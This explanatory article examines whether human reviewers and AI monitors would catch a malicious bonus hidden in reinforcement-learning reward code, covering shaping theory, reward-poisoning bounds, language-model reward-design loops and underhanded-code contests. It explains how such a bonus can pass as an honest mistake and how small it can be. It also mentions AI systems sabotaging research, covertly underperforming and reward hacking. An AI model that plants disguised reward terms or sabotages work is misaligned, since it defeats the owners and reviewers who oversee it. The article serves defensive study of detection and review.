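# Whether human reviewers and AI monitors would catch a malicious bonus hidden in reward code

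## Reward code and what it means to hide a bonus in it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, code called the reward function returns a number that rates the result, and the training procedure adjusts the program to maximise the total over time. Researchers have used it to train controllers for robots, heating systems, power grids and satellite networks. Engineers write the reward function, often a few dozen lines of Python, and the controller learns its behaviour from that function instead of from explicit instructions for each situation.

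So anyone who can edit those lines can change how the machine runs. A *hidden bonus* is a term that looks like ordinary code but that somebody added to a reward function to make the controller learn something its owner does not want. The program still runs and the training still works. The finished controller has the behaviour that the line produced, but does not contain the line itself. A colleague who reads the change, an automated test, or a language model that looks for sabotage might catch the bonus.

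### Training a controller

Suppose a controller runs the electric heater in a hot-water tank. At every step it receives the *state*, which is the measurements available to it, such as the water temperature and the time left until someone wants a shower. It then picks an *action*, either turning the heater on or leaving it off. The water warms or cools, and the reward function returns a *reward* for that step. The *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing an action in a given state. Training starts with a poor policy and improves it over many steps, usually in a simulator.

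What counts is the total over time, and later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead enters the total with weight γ^t. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value, and a constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 100r. A small difference of 0.2 per step therefore adds up to 20 over the long run.

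The reward decides which way the training pushes. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned" because nothing else in that sum is specific to the task. That is slightly too strong, since the same reward can give very different results under different training settings, as *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

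*Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues, 2015) reports a 40-day lab experiment in which a learned controller ran a real water heater and cut its energy cost by 15% compared with a thermostat. Khan, Pradeep and Brusey (2026), in *Deadline-Aware, Energy-Efficient Control of Domestic Immersion Hot Water Heaters*, trained a controller in simulation to bring 50 kg of water to a target temperature by a deadline, with one on-or-off decision every two minutes. Their reward subtracts α times the energy used at each step and, at the deadline, β times the number of degrees by which the water misses its target. They set α to 1.86 × 10⁻⁸ per joule and β to 0.03 per degree, so that one more step of heating subtracts less (about 0.013) than one degree of error. In a representative run, the trained controller used 54% less energy than a rule that heats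 at full power until the water is warm.

An inspector can read an ordinary thermostat's target off the dial, but a learned controller has no dial. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, once a learned controller replaces the regulator, the reward must convey everything that the error signal (the gap between target and measurement) used to convey. The review adds that replacement is rarely total, and describes a conventional low-level controller that adjusts the learned controller's actions to keep them within the system's limits. That low-level controller would stop a hidden bonus from pushing the machine past those limits, but not from changing its behavior within them.

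### The tank and one extra term

A simpler tank will do for the arithmetic. Its water may sit anywhere from 58 to 65 °C. Holding it at 60 °C costs 1.0 unit of energy per step, and holding it at 64 °C costs 1.2, since a hotter tank loses more heat to the room. An honest reward function could look like this:

```python
def reward(temp, energy):
    r = -energy                   # -1.0 at 60 °C, -1.2 at 64 °C
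    if temp < 58 or temp > 65:
        r = r - 10                # outside the permitted band
    return r
```

Compare just two ways of running the tank. At 60 °C the reward is −1.0 per step and at 64 °C it is −1.2, so training favours the cooler setting. (A real controller would drift further down, towards 58 °C, but two temperatures are enough here.) Now put in one more term, just before the last line:

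```python
    if temp > 63:
        r = r + b
```

Holding 64 °C now yields −1.2 + b per step, while holding 60 °C still yields −1.0. If b is large enough, the trained controller keeps the tank at 64 °C and the owner pays for a fifth more energy. The temperature stays within the permitted band, so no alarm goes off and nobody complains of cold water.

Published rewards look much like this one. The reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) is a weighted sum of a power penalty and a comfort penalty. The comfort penalty is zero between 20 and 26 °C and grows with every degree outside that range. A weight ω between 0 and 1 balances the two penalties, and two more constants scale them. Somebody chose all five numbers, including the temperature limits, and a reader who has only the formula cannot tell whether ω should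 be 0.5 or 0.6. These choices matter. *PIRS* (2026), which proposes a reward design for buildings, notes that earlier studies consistently report high sensitivity to how the reward is specified.

A fault in reward code can be a *logic error* or a *design choice*. A logic error is code that contradicts its comments or specification, such as a line that adds a bonus under a comment describing a penalty. A design choice is a weight, threshold or selection that a reviewer could argue for or against. Unless a comment or specification contradicts the extra term in the tank example, a reviewer has to treat it as a design choice and debate whether it is a good one.

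### Four explanations for the same behaviour

A colleague who sees the new term has several explanations to choose from, and most of them are innocent.

The hot-water term could be *shaping*. Rewards often come late or seldom, so engineers add terms that guide the learner along the way, and a small reward for hot water might help with a tank that starts cold. (One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but the term above does not have that form.) Extra terms of uncertain value are normal in this field. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results are sub-optimal. When reward code is written this way, "we added it and it trained better" is an ordinary explanation for a line.

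It could also be an honest mistake. Perhaps the engineer wanted a safety margin below the upper limit, meant to subtract b above 63 °C, and typed a plus sign. Even careful work contains small ambiguities. Khan and colleagues give the heater's power as 6,000 W when they describe the actions, but they calculate the energy penalty with 5,700 W, the figure after efficiency losses. The formula alone doesn't show whether "energy" means electricity drawn or heat delivered, though the 5% difference changes nothing of substance.

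A hidden bonus can match a mistake character for character. The two differ in the programmer's intent, which isn't visible in the code.

*Reward hacking* looks the same from outside as a hidden bonus, but the code need not contain a suspicious line. It happens when a policy finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward from a function written in good faith. For example, if the tank's temperature sensor sits right beside the heating element, a policy might learn to fire short bursts that keep the sensor at 60 °C while most of the water stays cool. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into those where the reward itself is flawed and those where the environment is too loosely constrained, but says the boundary is fuzzy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns reward for coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously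 low. It recommends logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward. With a hidden bonus, the policy doesn't need to find a loophole, because it learns the behavior that the saboteur intended the code to reward.

An owner who finds the tank at 64 °C could therefore blame the learning algorithm, a typing error or an over-eager engineer before suspecting sabotage. But a reviewer only needs to object that the term makes the tank run hot, because the term is then removed whether or not anybody proves intent. Proof of intent matters for what happens to the author afterwards.

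A malicious bonus hidden in reward code is an example of *underhanded code*, which looks innocent and is easy to misunderstand, but does something malevolent. This definition comes from David A. Wheeler, whom Orlitzky (2021) quoted on a security mailing list in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks*. It excludes code that is merely hard to read. Programmers have held contests in writing underhanded code.

### Who could write the term

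The most obvious person to hide a bonus is an employee with permission to change the controller's code. A contributor to a shared library could also do it, since few operators write all of their own code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe industrial machine-learning code as a mixture of open-source projects with dozens of contributors, modules from vendors, and in-house code. They studied malicious changes to the *loss*, the number that ordinary machine learning tries to make small and the closest equivalent of a reward. They found that manual code review was then the only defence against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. Popular projects did test their loss code, but the tests checked only the shape of the output, for instance whether it was a single number, and not its value. A test like that would pass for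 the tank whatever the value of b.

The third possible author is a language model asked to write the reward. It might add a bad term by accident, because a person told it to, or because it has aims of its own, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers. The evidence for that last possibility is thin so far. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that current models do not appear to sabotage research unprompted, though some have shown signs of covertly underperforming. But language models already write reward functions, and the way they do it leaves little opportunity for anyone to read the code.

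### How language models write reward functions

Eureka, a 2023 system whose design later ones followed, takes a plain-language description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward code. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, uses these to write 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a separate policy on each candidate and scores each policy with a fitness function, a measure of task success that people supplied beforehand. It then summarizes how each component of the best candidate changed during training, and GPT-4 uses that summary to write 16 improved versions. After five rounds, Eureka returns the best function it found. Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task, testing 400 candidates for each, and the best functions beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks.

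People can supply their own reward function as a starting point for this loop, or describe in words what they dislike about the robot's behaviour. Both are optional, and neither requires anyone to read the code that GPT-4 wrote. Anyone who did read it would be helped by the fact that Eureka prompts the model to return each component of the reward separately, so an extra term would show up under its own name with its own values.

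In the same experiments, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards they outperformed, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better. A reviewer therefore can't treat a machine-written reward as suspicious just because no engineer would have written it that way.

Later systems mostly removed people from the process. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the earlier methods into those that often need human feedback, such as Text2Reward and REvolve, and those that rely on extensive search, such as Eureka. When people do give feedback, they tend to judge behaviour. Liu and colleagues say the human-feedback methods refine rewards using people's comments on visualised behaviour, and they count the manual work as a weakness because it limits scale.

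In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the penalty functions that keep voltages and line loads in power distribution grids within limits. The grid operator sets the weight on operating cost, while the model sets the weights on the penalties. Before training, the system checks that the code runs and that the penalty rises as a violation gets worse. The second check tests the penalty's values, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found no comparable test in the popular frameworks. But it covers only violations, so it does not test for a bonus that favors one permitted voltage over another. Yang and colleagues say the whole process needs little intervention from the operator.

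*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that by design omits the human measure of success, the only part of Eureka's loop that did not come from the model. In LEARN-Opt, a language model writes the reward function from a text description, then uses the same description to write the metrics for evaluating it, and three automated judges vote on the winner. The tests on the reward code check whether it runs and whether its output has the right shape and type. If the model misread the task, by accident or on purpose, the same error could appear in both the reward and the metrics.

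The 2026 systems search in more sophisticated ways. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree search over candidate rewards on 17 low-level control tasks. MLREF, by Liu and colleagues, builds each reward as a weighted sum of named modules and keeps the successful modules in a pool for reuse. The weights depend partly on the model's judgment and partly on how closely each module's output tracks performance. A defender could compare each module's written description with its code, but a bad module that does well in training carries over into later rewards.

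In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write rewards for routing data between satellites. One agent proposes a reward. A second checks that every variable it needs exists in the simulator, writes the Python and puts it straight into training. A third turns the results into instructions for the next attempt. The search stops once the network delivers more data than it does under the experts' reward, which happened by the third round. In the final test, the Opus version came within about 3% of the expert baseline, using several mechanisms that the experts' reward lacks. The second agent also writes a document explaining each refined reward. This is the closest thing to an aid for reviewers in any of these systems, but it comes from the same agent that wrote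 the code.

Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, use a language model to score how well a grid controller follows operating rules that are hard to put into formulas. The score becomes part of the reward. When a score looks doubtful, a human expert can correct it or revise the scoring rules before it influences training further. This method gave the best overall performance in their simulations. The expert reviews the scores, but the procedure doesn't cover the reward code.

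None of the loops described here requires a person to read the reward function. They are research systems that run in simulation, and a company could easily add a human review at the end, when hundreds of candidates have been narrowed to one. These papers don't address whether companies do so. The review would be worthwhile, if only because, as *PIRS* notes, machine-written rewards aren't guaranteed to match the standards of the field.

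### Measuring whether a check works

*Code review* means that someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. If the tank's reward file has 40 lines and a change adds two, a reviewer typically sees the two new lines with a few old ones around them. An *AI monitor* is a language model that reads code, or a record of work, and rates how suspicious it is. Somebody has to choose the score at which a change goes to a person for a closer look. If the monitor gives the tank change 72 out of 100, the change gets that closer look with a threshold of 60 but passes with a threshold of 80.

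Judging such a check takes two rates, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every hidden bonus but also flag every harmless change. If a check flags 14 of 20 changes that contain a hidden bonus, its *detection rate* is 70%. If it also flags 30 of 200 harmless changes, its *false-alarm rate* is 15%.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a check separates malicious cases from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two malicious changes score 80 and 40 and three harmless ones score 60, 30 and 10, there are six pairs of a malicious and a harmless change. The malicious change scores higher in every pair except 40 against 60, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

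Shenoy and colleagues asked people to audit records of AI safety research for sabotage. The AUROC was 0.59, meaning that when an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project had drawn more suspicion 59% of the time. The margin of error, 0.37 to 0.77, includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Counting every suspicion of 54% or more as an alarm gave a detection rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised detection to 82% and false alarms to 73%, but did not make the auditors better at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

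False alarms are a bigger problem when sabotage is rare. If 10 of 1,000 changes are malicious, a check with the first pair of rates flags about 5 of them and about 307 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real. Shenoy and colleagues get about the same share, 1.6%, in their own illustration. False alarms are somewhat less of a problem for reward functions than for code in general, because reward functions are short and an owner could probably follow up every alarm about them.

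Searches of the research literature and the web found no experiment that gave reviewers or monitors a set of reward functions, some with a hidden bonus, and counted how many of the bonuses they caught. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes the closest work, Auditing Sabotage Bench, which tested language models, and people working with them, on nine machine-learning research codebases and sabotaged variants of them. The codebases named in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) all belong to AI safety research, and none is a controller's reward. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attack on reinforcement learning through its suppliers, but the attack relies on the behaviour of another agent in the training environment and leaves the reward code untouched.

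## When an added term changes what the controller learns

A reviewer who finds an unfamiliar term in a reward function first needs to know whether it would change the trained controller. Many terms would not. A theorem from 1999 shows that one family of terms never changes the best policy. For other terms, a reviewer can sometimes calculate how large a bonus must be before it affects the controller.

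### The tipping point of a plain bonus

In the water-tank example, each step at 64 °C uses an extra 0.2 units of energy. Ignoring the transition between the two temperatures, the hotter setting earns a higher total reward once the bonus b exceeds 0.2. With b = 0.21 and γ = 0.99, the long-run totals are −99 for the hot tank and −100 for the cool one. This 1% difference is enough to make the best policy run the tank four degrees hotter.

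If heating the water from 60 to 64 °C takes 5 extra units of energy, the bonus must be 0.05 larger per step (5 × (1 − γ)) to make up for it, which raises the threshold to about 0.25. The increase is small because the extra energy is used only once, while the bonus is added repeatedly over a long horizon.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the other reward terms. In Khan and colleagues' immersion-heater reward, each step of heating subtracts about 0.013, so a term that added 0.013 for every step with the heater on would cancel the energy penalty. The same amount added to the tank's reward would not change what the controller learns.

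### Terms that cancel themselves out

Suppose an engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following reward whenever the system moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal, whatever Φ is. The intuition, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains it, is that each step adds a potential and the very next step subtracts it again. Writing out the discounted total over T steps makes this visible:

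F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1)

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1))]

= γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so the middle terms cancel. As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero, and if Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the top-ranked policy stays the same.

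Klassen (2016) goes through the proof one action at a time in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. Q\*(s, a) is the best total obtainable after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q\*(s, a). Every action available in state s loses the same Φ(s), so the best one stays best. Klassen notes that the same shift holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

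For the tank, take Φ = 10 above 63 °C and Φ = 0 below:

```python
    phi_now  = 10 if temp > 63 else 0
    phi_next = 10 if next_temp > 63 else 0
    r = r + 0.99 * phi_next - phi_now
```

The added term is 0.99 × 10 − 0 = +9.9 on the step that enters the hot range and 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 on each later step there. If the controller stays there forever, the discounted total is 9.9 − 0.1 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 9.9 − 9.9 = 0. If it leaves, the term is −10 on that step, which also brings the discounted total to zero.

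Extra energy for the hot setting costs 20 over the long run, so a term has to add more than 20 to move the tank:

| Term for temperatures above 63 °C | Total it adds if the tank goes to 64 °C and stays | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 °C |
| Plain bonus of 0.10 per step | +10 | 60 °C |
| Plain bonus of 0.21 per step | +21 | 64 °C |
| Shaping with Φ = 10 | 0 | 60 °C |

Someone who skims the file for suspiciously large numbers would stop at the harmless coefficient of 10 and miss the harmful plain bonus of 0.21.

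The terms cancel only if the γ in the shaping line equals the γ used in training, which is often set in a different file, so a reviewer has to check both. If an engineer leaves γ out and writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s), an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) remains at every step. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 10, that is 0.1, half of what it takes to move the tank, and it grows with Φ.

The other detail concerns tasks that end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Bahrpeyma (2026), explains that the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) must not depend on what the controller did, and that the usual way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero in every final state. Suppose the tank's task ends after 50 steps and the code leaves Φ at 10 in the final state. A policy that heats the water just before the end then keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6, for very little extra energy. An honest engineer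 could easily make either mistake.

### Every other form fails somewhere

If no Φ gives the added term the potential form, then there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. This is the second half of the theorem, as reproduced in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection.

The argument is short. Pick a state x where the system can rest for good, and let G(s) be the total that the added term F pays for going from s straight to x and staying. If every detour paid the same total as the direct route, so that F(s, s′) + γG(s′) = G(s) for all s and s′, then F would have the potential form with Φ = −G. A term without that form must therefore pay more or less for at least one detour than for the direct route. Now build an environment in which the detour and the direct route are the only choices, and set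 the original reward to favour one of them by slightly less than F favours the other. The added term reverses the choice. (If F depends on the action as well, two actions that lead to the same place but collect different amounts serve the same purpose.)

The theorem shows that no form other than the potential form is safe for all dynamics, but Bahrpeyma warns that this doesn't mean every other form does harm. The plain bonus of 0.10 in the table, for example, lacks the potential form and still leaves the tank at 60 °C. A reviewer who finds the potential form can therefore conclude that the added term doesn't change the best policy, while its absence is only a reason to do the arithmetic for the plant in question.

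Reviewers will often have to do that arithmetic. The rewards that language models wrote in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) carry no such guarantee, because nothing restricted them to the potential form and some included extras such as penalties for standing still. The paper also separates bonuses given once, for reaching a milestone, from bonuses given at every step. A one-off bonus can't accumulate, though it can still change which route is best. If the tank's controller got a bonus of 5 the first time the water passed 63 °C, and the penalty for heating it that far were less than 5, the best policy would heat the water to 64 °C once and then let it cool. With a repeated bonus, the best policy would keep the tank hot permanently. In a task that can end early, a repeated bonus may also reward delaying the end.

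The best-known failure of this kind comes from a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm, whose 1998 account Klassen quotes, rewarded the learner for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version subtracts 1 point per move and adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward earns +2 and a move back earns −1, so going back and forth forever earns more than the 100 points for arriving. Under the potential form, the move back also subtracts the 3 points gained by moving forward, so the learner no longer gains by repeating the loop.

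*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured the same effect under controlled conditions. Agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal, through a single gap in a wall or a strip of lava, seeing only the squares around them. One version of the reward gave a bonus for each step that shortened the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for steps that lengthened it. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task, and nearly all their test runs ended in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Agents trained with the same distance measure as a potential reached success rates of 97% on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

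### What real training does with a harmless term

The theorem applies to optimal policies, but real training rarely reaches one. Training stops after a finite number of steps, and a neural network only approximates the values that the proof treats as exact. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that the guarantee covers the end point of learning but not its speed, and that a badly chosen Φ can slow learning without limit.

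In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found final success rates of 76% with no shaping, 61% with the straight-line potential and 93% with a potential based on the shortest walkable path. All three rewards have essentially the same best policy. The gap between 76% and 61% is within the noise. The shortest-path potential sped up learning at both view sizes they tested, but only slightly at the wider one.

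The straight-line potential also raised the share of early training episodes that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. This was a side effect of the rule about final states. Φ was negative everywhere on the way and zero at the end, so any ending, including lava, immediately gave a positive shaping reward. Halfway along the path, a step into lava gave about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. Lava and the goal give the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, but a policy that is still close to random falls in more often. On the wall task with the narrower view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every unshaped agent did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, a small per-step reward left over from discounting, but it did not account for the failures.

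Even an ideal potential may not help much. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) computed the potential directly from the known mathematical solution to a trading game. It then trained five pairs of policies, using shaping for one policy in each pair. Shaping raised the mean payoff by 1.57, but the uncertainty interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the payoff improved in only three of the five pairs.

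In 2003, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimate of each state's value is Φ. The shaping line in the tank therefore has the same effect as starting training with hot water's value overestimated by 10 points. Enough experience corrects the estimate, but a short training run may end before that happens. The proof covers learners that store values in a table, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it applies to neural networks.

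A reviewer who approves every term in potential form can therefore be sure that those terms don't change which controller is optimal, but they could still disrupt training. That risk seems smaller, at least for the kind of sabotage in the tank example. A saboteur wants the finished controller to behave in a particular way, while bad shaping mostly produces a controller that performs poorly, which gives its owner good reason to investigate.

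### How large the change has to be

*Reward poisoning* means altering the rewards during training so that the learner adopts a policy the attacker chose. For a defender, the useful part of this research is its lower bounds, because they give the smallest change that a check must be able to detect.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, proved one for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action:

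Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × gap / 2

The gap is the smallest difference, across all states, between the long-run values of the best and second-best actions. If every reward changes by less than Δ₁, the learner still ends up with the correct policy. If the tank's controller picks its temperature once and keeps it, the gap is 120 − 100 = 20 and Δ₁ is 0.1. This agrees with the tipping point of 0.2, since an attacker could raise the reward for 64 °C by 0.1 and lower the reward for 60 °C by 0.1.

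The guarantee is much weaker for a controller that decides afresh at every step. One step at the wrong temperature reduces the total reward by only 0.2, which brings Δ₁ down to 0.001. The formula is very cautious here, because a plain bonus must still reach 0.2 to change the tank's temperature. Even so, nobody can dismiss a discrepancy as too small to matter without doing the arithmetic for that controller.

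As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing the reward so that good and bad actions are far apart in value. Multiplying the tank's whole reward by ten wouldn't help much, because whoever writes the bonus can multiply it by ten as well. An explicit penalty for water above 61 °C would help more. A hidden bonus would have to be larger than the penalty, and the two lines would visibly contradict each other, so the bonus would be closer to a logic error than to a debatable design choice.

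In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) asked how much an attacker must change the reward function to make a chosen policy the best one by some margin. They proved that a sufficient change always exists, so someone who edits rewards can induce any behaviour the machine can carry out. Their lower bound on the change is the product of two factors. One measures how badly the chosen policy does under the original reward, compared with policies that differ from it in a single state. The other, α/2, measures how independent the next state is of the current state and action. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted total reward.

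The bound is less useful for machines than it looks, because α is zero in any system where two different choices lead with certainty to two different states, such as a simple tank model. Its first factor still shows that teaching a very wasteful behaviour takes a large added term, while a tiny one can change a choice between two nearly equal options. The sabotage that is hardest to see in the numbers therefore generally does the least harm by the owner's own measure. That is only partly reassuring, since the reward may leave out things the owner cares about, such as wear on a valve.

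A bonus that works in practice will probably be larger than the minimum. At b = 0.21 the hot setting is ahead by only 1 point in 100, and training that varies from run to run could easily miss an advantage that small. Rakhsha and colleagues' definition requires the chosen policy to win by a margin, and in their simulations a larger margin required a larger change.

### The trace in the training rewards

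The usual training procedure uses only the numbers that the reward function returns, not its code. If a term returns zero at every step of training, deleting it would leave every update, and therefore the finished controller, unchanged. An effective bonus therefore has to change some of the rewards during training, however innocent its code looks. Anyone who stored the rewards along with the measurements used to compute them has a record of those changes.

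With b = 0.21, the tank's log would show a step at 64 °C with 1.2 units of energy and a reward of −0.99. The honest function gives −1.20 for the same step. Reward code normally returns the same output for the same input, so the discrepancy is exact and one step is enough to reveal it. The total reward alone would not reveal the bonus and might even reassure the owner, because the sabotaged run finishes with −0.99 per step, slightly better than the −1.00 of an honest run. Detecting the bonus this way requires a log that includes temperature and energy, and someone who knows what the reward for those values should have been.

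How long the trace lasts depends on where the altered rewards fall. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that if they fall on the behaviour the attacker wants, the change recurs every time the learner behaves that way. The tank bonus is of this kind, so it appears in the log more often as the controller gets better at holding 64 °C. If the altered rewards fall only on the alternatives, they become rarer as the learner stops trying them, so a log of the last few thousand steps could miss most of them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a class of simplified tasks and finds that in some of them the total change has to keep growing in proportion to the length of training, while in others it can grow more slowly. Owners seldom know which kind of task they have, so it is safest to keep the rewards from the whole run.

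A bonus does not always show up in the log. Some learners plan by applying the reward function to hypothetical situations, and a bonus given only in those situations would be missing from a log of real steps. A neural network can also generalize from a few states to many others, so a bonus that barely appears in the log may have a large effect. Many training programs, including Khabibullaev and Dandekar's, rescale rewards before using them, and a log of the rescaled values is hard to compare with anything. Logging the raw value of each term separately avoids that problem.

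A trace also shows only that a term changed the reward, and harmless shaping does that too. In the trading game, potential-based shaping increased the spread of the per-step rewards by about 75% without changing which policy was best, so an alarm for unusual reward values would have gone off. Undiscounted sums can mislead as well. Over 1,000 steps in the hot range, the harmless shaping term with Φ = 10 adds up to −90 and the harmful bonus of 0.21 adds up to +210, so both look like large interventions. Discounting from the start of the run gives about 0 for the shaping term and 21 for the bonus, which is above the 20 needed to move the tank. Engineers can apply this kind of arithmetic to any reward function they can run, by measuring its distance from a trusted version or by testing stored training data, without first spotting the suspicious line.

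## What underhanded-code contests show

Most projects rely on people reading the code to catch malicious changes. Programmers have held underhanded-code contests since 2004. These contests don't yield a detection rate, because the judges know that every entry is malicious and see no honest programs alongside them. But the contests have produced a public collection of disguised faults, most with explanations, so researchers can ask which checks would have exposed each one.

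### The contests and their rules

The first contest was the Obfuscated V Contest, held around the 2004 US presidential election. Its organiser, Horn (2004, *The Obfuscated V contest*), asked for a program that reads a string of letters and counts each K as a vote for Kerry, each B for Bush, each N for Nader and anything else as "other". The program had to look right while favouring one candidate. Some entries cheated on any day, while others counted correctly until election day, 2 November. The rules called for a trial run of the second kind on 1 November to confirm that they still counted correctly. The judges were then to read all the programs, run the one that looked most correct, and declare it the winner if it miscounted. Entrants earned a bonus if the total number of votes was still right, since a plausible total makes a miscount harder to notice.

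Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest a year later. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, with a new task each time. In the contest's *FAQ*, he credits Horn's contest, which impressed him because even a program that only counts characters could fail on a single day and so escape testing. Entrants wrote luggage-routing software one year that loses a bag when a clerk types a particular comment, and surveillance software another year that secretly alerts the person being watched.

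Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The Underhanded Solidity Contest ran in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Heintel (2020), in *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*, explains that short, clean entries score higher because anyone can hide a flaw in long, messy code. Entries are less plausible if they use an unusual construct for no clear reason, and original ideas score higher than known ones. Under the rules in Solidity (2024), entrants explain the flaw in a separate file, so that the judges first read the code without knowing where to look. The 2022 task was to write an exchange that looks fair but that somebody can manipulate, and it drew 19 entries (Solidity, 2022).

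### Faults that pass as mistakes

The Underhanded C Contest gives extra points for a fault that would pass as an honest mistake if found. The rules in Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) specify a beginner's mistake. That year's winner left one comma out of a list of words. A style checker that flags adjoining strings would reveal the missing comma, as would a test of every word on the list. The organisers praised a runner-up for code that looked just amateurish enough for the bug to seem clumsy rather than deliberate.

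Someone who writes a fault like that is hard to accuse and can try again next month. An owner who keeps a record of corrections has a better chance of catching them. Honest mistakes should raise a plant's energy use about as often as they lower it, so if one engineer's mistakes always raise it, the owner has reason to ask that engineer about them.

The 2015 task is the closest to the numerical code in a controller. Underhanded C Contest (2015) describes two countries that have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads under inspection. The inspectors are not allowed to see a warhead's radiation scan, because it contains design secrets, so a program compares the scan with a reference pattern and reports only yes or no. Entrants wrote the comparison function, which takes two lists of numbers and a threshold. It had to reject mismatched scans reliably in ordinary use but accept a fake under conditions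 that the host country could arrange. A common formula scored better than a home-made one, because a home-made one might arouse suspicion.

Linus Åkesson's winning entry runs to about 60 lines and uses a standard method throughout, according to the Underhanded C Contest results. *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, a press release from the sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes Craver as saying the code looks "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The fault is that two files use different formats for the same numbers, and a reader who misses that will find nothing else odd. A second, independently written comparison should expose the fault, because the mismatch distorts the similarity score for ordinary scans too, even where the final yes or no is correct.

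More than 40 people entered that year, and about a third of them relied on the same quirk of floating-point arithmetic. Another entry failed if someone tampered with the system clock, which made the measurements negative. Checking that every measurement and intermediate result stays within its physical range is a simple defence against faults like these, and it works equally well in a reward function.

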